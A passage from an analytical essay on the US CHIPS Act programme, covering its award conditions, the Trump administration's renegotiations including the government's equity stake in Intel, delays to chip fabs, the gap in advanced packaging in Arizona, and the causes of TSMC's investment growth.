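Many critics blamed the delays on side conditions. The journalist Ezra Klein had called the program an example of "everything-bagel liberalism," in which a government loads one project with too many unrelated goals. The best-known condition required companies seeking large awards to submit a plan for child care. Schmidt sympathized with the general complaint but said this example was wrong. He had spent hundreds of hours negotiating with the companies, perhaps 30 minutes of them on child care. The office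 asked for a plan without dictating its contents, and Micron was already building a child care center in Boise because it needed one to attract workers.

The Davis-Bacon Act of 1931, which requires contractors on federally funded construction to pay the local prevailing wage, caused far more trouble. When the office funded a fab already under construction, the company had to find out what each contractor had paid its workers before the award. Schmidt said this could mean tracking down 20,000 workers who had left the site. Environmental review was also a threat until Congress exempted most of the projects in 2024. Schmidt and his colleagues were judging their own work, but their account is believable because it includes their mistakes. It suggests that the critics were right that the conditions were a burden, but wrong about which ones.

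### Intel and the missing customers

The office split its funding for logic chips among the three companies that could make leading-edge chips. Fisher said some people wanted everything to go to TSMC, the clear market leader, while others wanted nothing to go to a Taiwanese company. He thought the program needed TSMC to succeed, but that a market with only one capable supplier was unhealthy.

This meant betting heavily on Intel at a bad moment. Its share price dropped sharply after it announced results in August 2024, between the preliminary terms and the final contract, and it later removed its chief executive. Schmidt accepted that Intel was "a risky deal" but said that not doing one also carried a lot of risk, because so much of the American industry depended on the company. He and Fisher had often heard warnings about "another Solyndra," a reference to the solar company that failed after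 receiving a federal loan. Fisher replied that the same loan office had backed Tesla, and that a program with no failures would only fund what private investors would have funded anyway.

This is a reasonable defense of taking risks. Paying by milestone limited how much the government could lose, but it did not ensure that anyone would buy Intel's chips. The law paid companies to build fabs and gave Raimondo no way to make American chip designers order chips from those fabs.

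Kim and his former colleague Hassan Khan explained the problem in Stratechery's *An Interview with Dan Kim and Hassan Khan About CHIPS*. Khan said that preparing a chip for a foundry other than TSMC means risking at least $500 million, and that shareholders will ask why. The designers were uneasy about depending on one supplier, but each had good reasons to stay with it. The interviewer, Ben Thompson, thought the law should also have created demand. He suggested that even buying billions of dollars' worth of chips and throwing them in a landfill would help, because new production lines would have a guaranteed buyer.

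Without such a tool, the officials required applicants to show that they had customers, and called those customers to check. Kim said a call from the government sometimes reassured a hesitant buyer. The office also agreed to cover some of the cost of adapting designs so that companies could move work from TSMC to Intel or other foundries. Raimondo asked big chip buyers whether they would be willing to use a particular foundry, and Kim said she took care never to suggest that the government required it. Fisher called all of this the "bully pulpit" and wondered afterward whether they could have pushed harder.

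This is the strongest of the criticisms, and the officials largely agreed with it. The gap mattered most for Intel and Samsung, the two companies the office was funding to compete with TSMC, and least for TSMC itself, which already had Apple and Nvidia as customers.

### The total in January 2025

By the end of January 2025, Commerce had awarded up to $30.7 billion in direct funding to 19 companies and $5.5 billion in loans to two of them. The Congressional Research Service counted 40 projects, although GAO's list of 40 includes two that Commerce added in June. About 59 percent of the funding was for leading-edge logic, 20 percent for leading-edge memory and 10 percent for current-generation and mature chips. Another 12 companies had signed preliminary agreements for 18 projects but not final contracts.

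## What became of the awards, 2025 to December 2026

On March 4, 2025, about six weeks after Raimondo left office, President Trump told Congress to "get rid of" the CHIPS Act and use any leftover money to reduce the debt. According to the Congressional Research Service, he said that companies "don't spend" their awards on building fabs and that tariffs on imported chips would do more to bring factories to the country.

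The contracts required a company to spend its own money and reach a milestone before Commerce paid its share, which is inconsistent with the complaint about spending. Intel, which had the largest grant, certified in August 2025 that it had already spent at least $7.865 billion on its projects, as much as its whole award. The claim about tariffs is harder to judge because it depends on why companies expanded.

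Congress kept the law, and Trump set out to change the deals instead. At the end of March 2025 he created an Investment Accelerator inside the Commerce Department to run the CHIPS Program Office, and the White House promised "better CHIPS Act deals" than Biden's. Later that year, while Trump was attacking the negotiated subsidies, Congress raised the investment tax credit, which companies receive without negotiation, from 25 to 35 percent.

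Raimondo's successor, Howard Lutnick, told senators in June that direct funding of "4% or less" of a project's total value was "more appropriate."

By July 2026 the Congressional Research Service had found no award that Commerce had publicly cancelled or cut. But in June 2026, 17 months after Raimondo left, public records still showed no final award for twelve companies that had signed preliminary agreements under her. The largest of these agreements was with the chipmaker Wolfspeed, for up to $750 million.

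### Meeting the 4 percent standard

TSMC met Lutnick's standard without giving up any money. It announced a larger planned investment, so the same award became a smaller share of the total.

| Date | TSMC's planned US investment | Direct funding | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | $65 billion | $6.6 billion | 10.2% |
| March 2025 | $165 billion | $6.6 billion | 4.0% |
| July 2026 | $265 billion | $6.6 billion | 2.5% |

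The first increase came three months before Lutnick's testimony. Even with the $5 billion in loans that TSMC can draw on, federal support is 4.4 percent of the largest plan.

The standard is a poor test of whether taxpayers got a good price. Raimondo's office had tried to pay the minimum needed to get three particular fabs built. If those fabs needed only $4 billion, the government overpaid by $2.6 billion, and TSMC's later plans for other fabs do not change that. A company can also improve the ratio by announcing investments, which costs it little until it starts building.

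Micron also raised its planned investment, and on June 12, 2025 Commerce increased Micron's award by $275 million to $6.44 billion. The preliminary agreement for Micron's Virginia plant was also for $275 million, so the new administration appears to have completed a deal that Raimondo's team had outlined. For the larger award to stay below 4 percent of planned investment, Micron's plan had to exceed $161 billion, compared with about $125 billion when it signed in December 2024.

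Samsung had announced no change by July 2026, and its award was still 12.8 percent of a $37 billion plan. To meet the standard, Samsung would have had to more than triple the size of the plan or give back over $3 billion.

### The government's stake in Intel

Intel's contract changed far more. In August 2025 Trump called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his ties to China, then met him at the White House on August 11. Within two weeks Intel agreed to give the government a 9.9 percent stake.

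Intel's internal notes, which came out in a shareholder lawsuit, record how Commerce pressed for the deal. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) draws on WIRED's reporting of the court documents. Commerce lawyer David Shapiro warned Intel's chief financial officer against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation." He acknowledged that the board could refuse but said refusal would have consequences he could not predict. The board's minutes describe the proposed terms as unattractive, and the directors approved the deal two days later.

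The terms appear in Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a securities filing dated August 22:

- Commerce would pay the remaining $5.695 billion of Intel's factory award as soon as practicable. The size of the original award implies that Intel had already received about $2.2 billion.
- Intel would still have to earn another $3.175 billion under Secure Enclave, the program for making chips for the government.
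- The government would receive up to 433 million shares, at an effective price of between $20.00 and $20.74 each. That was below the market price.
- It would also receive warrants to buy another 240.5 million shares at $20. It can use them only if Intel's ownership of its foundry business falls below 51 percent, and they expire after five years.
- Commerce must vote with Intel's board on most questions.

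Trump said the country had paid nothing for the shares, which he valued at about $11 billion. That claim assumes Intel was bound to receive the $8.9 billion anyway. Under the 2024 contract, though, Intel had to reach milestones to collect the factory money. The government gave up its right to withhold $5.7 billion from Intel, which had already postponed its Ohio fab to 2030.

According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of August 27, Commerce also removed the project milestones, the requirement to share unexpectedly high profits, and the workforce conditions that went beyond existing law. Intel still cannot spend the money on dividends or share buybacks, and the agreement still restricts sales of control to foreign entities of concern.

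The China guardrails survived and still limit Intel's expansion of chip production in China and its joint research and licensing. A breach could force Intel to repay some or all of the money, but a Commerce Secretary who demanded repayment would now lower the value of the government's own shares in the company. Enforcement was already largely confidential, so outsiders would have trouble telling whether owning the shares had made the department more lenient.

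The best argument for the stake is that taxpayers share in Intel's success. The profit-sharing clause in the original contract was unlikely ever to pay out, whereas shares gain value much sooner. In June 2026 Trump said the stake was worth $60 billion, according to CBS News' *Intel shares leap after Trump says it's working with Apple*. That is nearly seven times the $8.9 billion the government agreed to pay.

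The stake might also help Intel keep its fabs and fill them with orders. Intel's chief financial officer said the arrangement was meant to deter Intel from selling its manufacturing business, since a sale would let the government buy cheap shares and dilute other shareholders. Shapiro had urged Intel to consider the value of having the administration on its side, including with customers. In June 2026 Trump announced that Intel was working with Apple to make chips in the United States. Raimondo's officials had wanted a customer like Apple for Intel, but the announcement does not show that the stake was the reason.

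One argument against the government owning Intel shares is that it now gains when Intel becomes more valuable, whether or not Intel builds more fabs. If cancelling an expensive factory raised the share price, the government would profit even though it had lost capacity it had paid for. Some analysts quoted by the Congressional Research Service also feared "inefficiency, politicization, and favoritism."

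Intel warned investors that the deal carried risks. Foreign governments might impose new restrictions on a company partly owned by the U.S. government, and Intel got 76 percent of its revenue from customers outside the United States. A court or a later administration might void the deal, and other governments that had promised Intel grants might also ask for shares.

The damage may also reach companies that never gave up shares. Chipmakers had worried in 2024 about who would later run the office, and within a year of Intel's signing, a new administration demanded a tenth of the company for money already under contract. As a result, any company that signs with Commerce has reason to ask for more money up front or to rely on the tax credit.

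So far the stake has served taxpayers well on paper. But it was a bad trade for the chip supply, because Commerce had tied its payments to construction and gave up that condition in exchange for shares. Shareholder Richard Paisner sued Intel's board and the Commerce Department in April 2026, arguing that the board "caved to the government's extortion." Intel's lawyers reply that the board negotiated and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants. A federal judge in Delaware is due to hear the case on December 10, 2026.

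Commerce has not taken equity in every company that received an award. GlobalFoundries, one of the recipients, said in August 2025 that the government had taken no stake in it. But in January 2026 the department proposed giving USA Rare Earth $277 million in CHIPS funding and up to $1.3 billion in loans in return for equity.

### The factories in December 2026

TSMC's first Phoenix fab has produced 4 nm chips in volume since late 2024, the company says. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) collected this and other dates for the site. The dates for several of the subsidized projects have moved, mostly later:

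| Project | Production or opening date first given | Latest date announced |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC, first Phoenix fab | 2024 | In volume production since late 2024 |
| TSMC, second Phoenix fab | 2026 | Second half of 2027 |
| Intel, New Albany, Ohio | 2025 | 2030 |
| Samsung, Taylor, Texas | 2024 | 2026, as set in April 2024 |
| Micron, first fab in Clay, New York | 2028 | Third quarter of 2030 |
| Amkor, packaging plant in Peoria, Arizona | 2027 | 2028 |

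The early TSMC dates come from TSMC (2022). In 2023 the company warned that a shortage of skilled installers would delay the first fab to 2025, but the delay was shorter than it feared. TSMC's schedule for the second fab slipped as far as 2028 before the company brought it forward. The building was finished in 2025, and TSMC planned to start moving in equipment in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to Chen (2026) in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*. Installing the machines and getting the line to make usable chips consistently will take most of another year.

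TSMC expects its third fab to make 2 nm and A16 chips by the end of the decade, and in July 2026 it was preparing the site for a fourth. On December 4 it broke ground on a fifth, with Trump attending, but gave no production date. Its chairman, C.C. Wei, spoke of an additional $100 billion, and Trump said this took the total investment to $365 billion. TSMC then told Reuters that Wei meant the $100 billion he had already mentioned in July, and that the total was still $265 billion (*TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory*, 2026). The White House stood by the larger figure.

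Intel's Ohio fab is the clearest case of a fab waiting for customers. In February 2025 the company postponed it from 2026 to 2030, citing the needs of its business and "broader market demand." In July it said it might cancel the project if it could not find more customers. Its agreement with Nvidia in September, to make products that work with Nvidia's AI systems, was encouraging. Construction was continuing in June 2026.

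Micron's delay in New York had other causes. Onondaga County, which handled local permits, blamed shortages of labor and supplies. Micron also planned to fill more than 200 acres of wetlands, so it needed an environmental review even after Congress exempted many CHIPS projects. It started work in January 2026 and then faced legal challenges. Amkor moved its plant to another site in Peoria after residents objected to the first one, although the city attributed the move to market demand and a larger project.

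### From Arizona to Taiwan and back

Raimondo had argued that America's position in AI rested on chips it neither made nor packaged. By July 2026 TSMC had made some of the first American-produced chips for Nvidia's GB300, a processor for AI data centers, on its 4 nm process in Phoenix. Saleem (2026), citing Taiwan's *Commercial Times*, reported in *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* that TSMC then had to send the chips to Taiwan for advanced packaging.

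In Taiwan, TSMC uses a process called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate) to place the processor and its memory side by side on a common base, with very dense wiring between them. The finished unit can then go back across the Pacific to Texas, where Foxconn has a GB300 server plant in Houston and Wistron has an assembly line in Dallas.

An American fab does little to protect this supply chain if Taiwan is cut off. The Phoenix plant could keep making the processor chips, but data centers could not use them until somebody packaged them. NIST had warned of this in 2023.

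If TSMC and Amkor keep to schedule, Phoenix will have made advanced chips for about four years without a large local plant to package them. TSMC started work on its first Arizona packaging plant in 2026. Kevin Zhang, a TSMC executive, said the company aimed to offer CoWoS and three-dimensional stacking there before 2029, according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026). Amkor's packaging plant nearby should start production in 2028.

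AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which comes from fabs in East Asia. SK hynix's Indiana plant will only package this memory, and Micron's first memory fab in New York will not open until 2030. Saleem overlooked the memory when writing that TSMC need only bring its CoWoS packaging to the United States to complete AI chip manufacturing there.

Not all of Phoenix's output goes into AI. Apple is the site's first and largest customer, and says the fab will make more than 100 million chips in 2026 for products such as iPhones, iPads and Apple Watches. AMD has tested server processors made there and plans to produce the next generation on the site's future 2 nm line. In an emergency, TSMC could in principle switch some 4 nm capacity from phones to AI processors, but the packaging would still be missing.

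### How close is 20 percent?

The American share of leading-edge logic is no longer zero. TSMC's 4 nm process uses extreme ultraviolet lithography and is smaller than 5 nm, so it meets both definitions of "leading-edge" that applied when Raimondo set her target.

Whether the share can reach 20 percent by 2030 depends on fabs that will have had little time to reach full output. TSMC's second fab should have been producing for two or three years by then, but its third fab and Intel's Ohio fab may only just have started. SIA's forecast of 28 percent by 2032 is little help because it uses a looser definition and dates from 2024, before Intel delayed Ohio to 2030 and TSMC quadrupled its plans.

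The target is much easier to reach if the definition stays as it was in 2024. TSMC aims to start volume production of A14, the generation after its 2 nm family, in 2028. It also plans to make A14 in Phoenix but has given no date for production there. If the definition moves with the industry, the 4 nm and 3 nm fabs in Arizona might not count by 2030, and most of the American share would have to come from TSMC's third fab, Intel and Samsung.

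### What caused the building boom?

TSMC's planned investment in Arizona grew from $12 billion in 2020 to $265 billion in 2026, according to TSMC. The government's award can explain only part of this. TSMC planned the first fab before the CHIPS Act, and it added the last $200 billion after signing its contract, with no increase in the award.

The case that the award led to more construction is strongest for the third fab, which TSMC added when it agreed to preliminary terms in April 2024. Todd Fisher has an obvious interest in his theory that a third fab leads to several more because, if it is right, his deal led to everything that followed.

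The Trump administration has an interest in the opposite account. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) presented TSMC's latest increase as the result of a January 2026 trade deal with Taiwan. TSMC attributed the same expansion to "strong US customer demand." Both explanations could be right, and TSMC has good reason not to contradict either, since it sells to American customers and faces American tariffs.

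Demand explains the timing best. In December 2025 news outlets reported that TSMC was moving its second fab forward from 2028 to 2027, and an executive gave "AI-related demand from our customers" as the reason. Intel also had a large award, could claim the same tax credit and faced the same tariff threats, but it delayed its Ohio project because it lacked customers. Two companies are a small sample, but the comparison suggests that policy alone could not get a fab finished quickly.

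Demand does not explain why the fabs are in Arizona, because TSMC could have served the same customers by building more in Taiwan. Something had to make the American site worth its extra cost or political trouble. The prospect of subsidies probably helped well before the first award, as evidence of early hiring from the National Bureau of Economic Research suggests. But hiring patterns cannot show how many fabs companies would have built without public money.

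After 2025 the tax credit was probably a bigger incentive than any new grant. The company in the earlier example would be $7 billion better off building its $20 billion fab in Taiwan. The 25 percent credit covered $5 billion of that difference, leaving $2 billion for an award to cover. At 35 percent, the credit is worth the full $7 billion, so the company needs no award.

The credit covers only projects that begin construction before December 31, 2026. TSMC broke ground on its fifth fab 27 days before that deadline. The company did not mention the deadline and had enough orders to justify the fab, but waiting until January could have cost it billions of dollars.

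The effect of tariffs is the hardest to assess, because the threat of them coincided with both the larger credit and the surge in AI orders. TSMC announced its $100 billion increase in March 2025, before Congress raised the credit, which is some evidence for Trump's view. But AI demand probably accounts for most of the growth in TSMC's plans since then, while the credit and trade pressure helped put that growth in Arizona.
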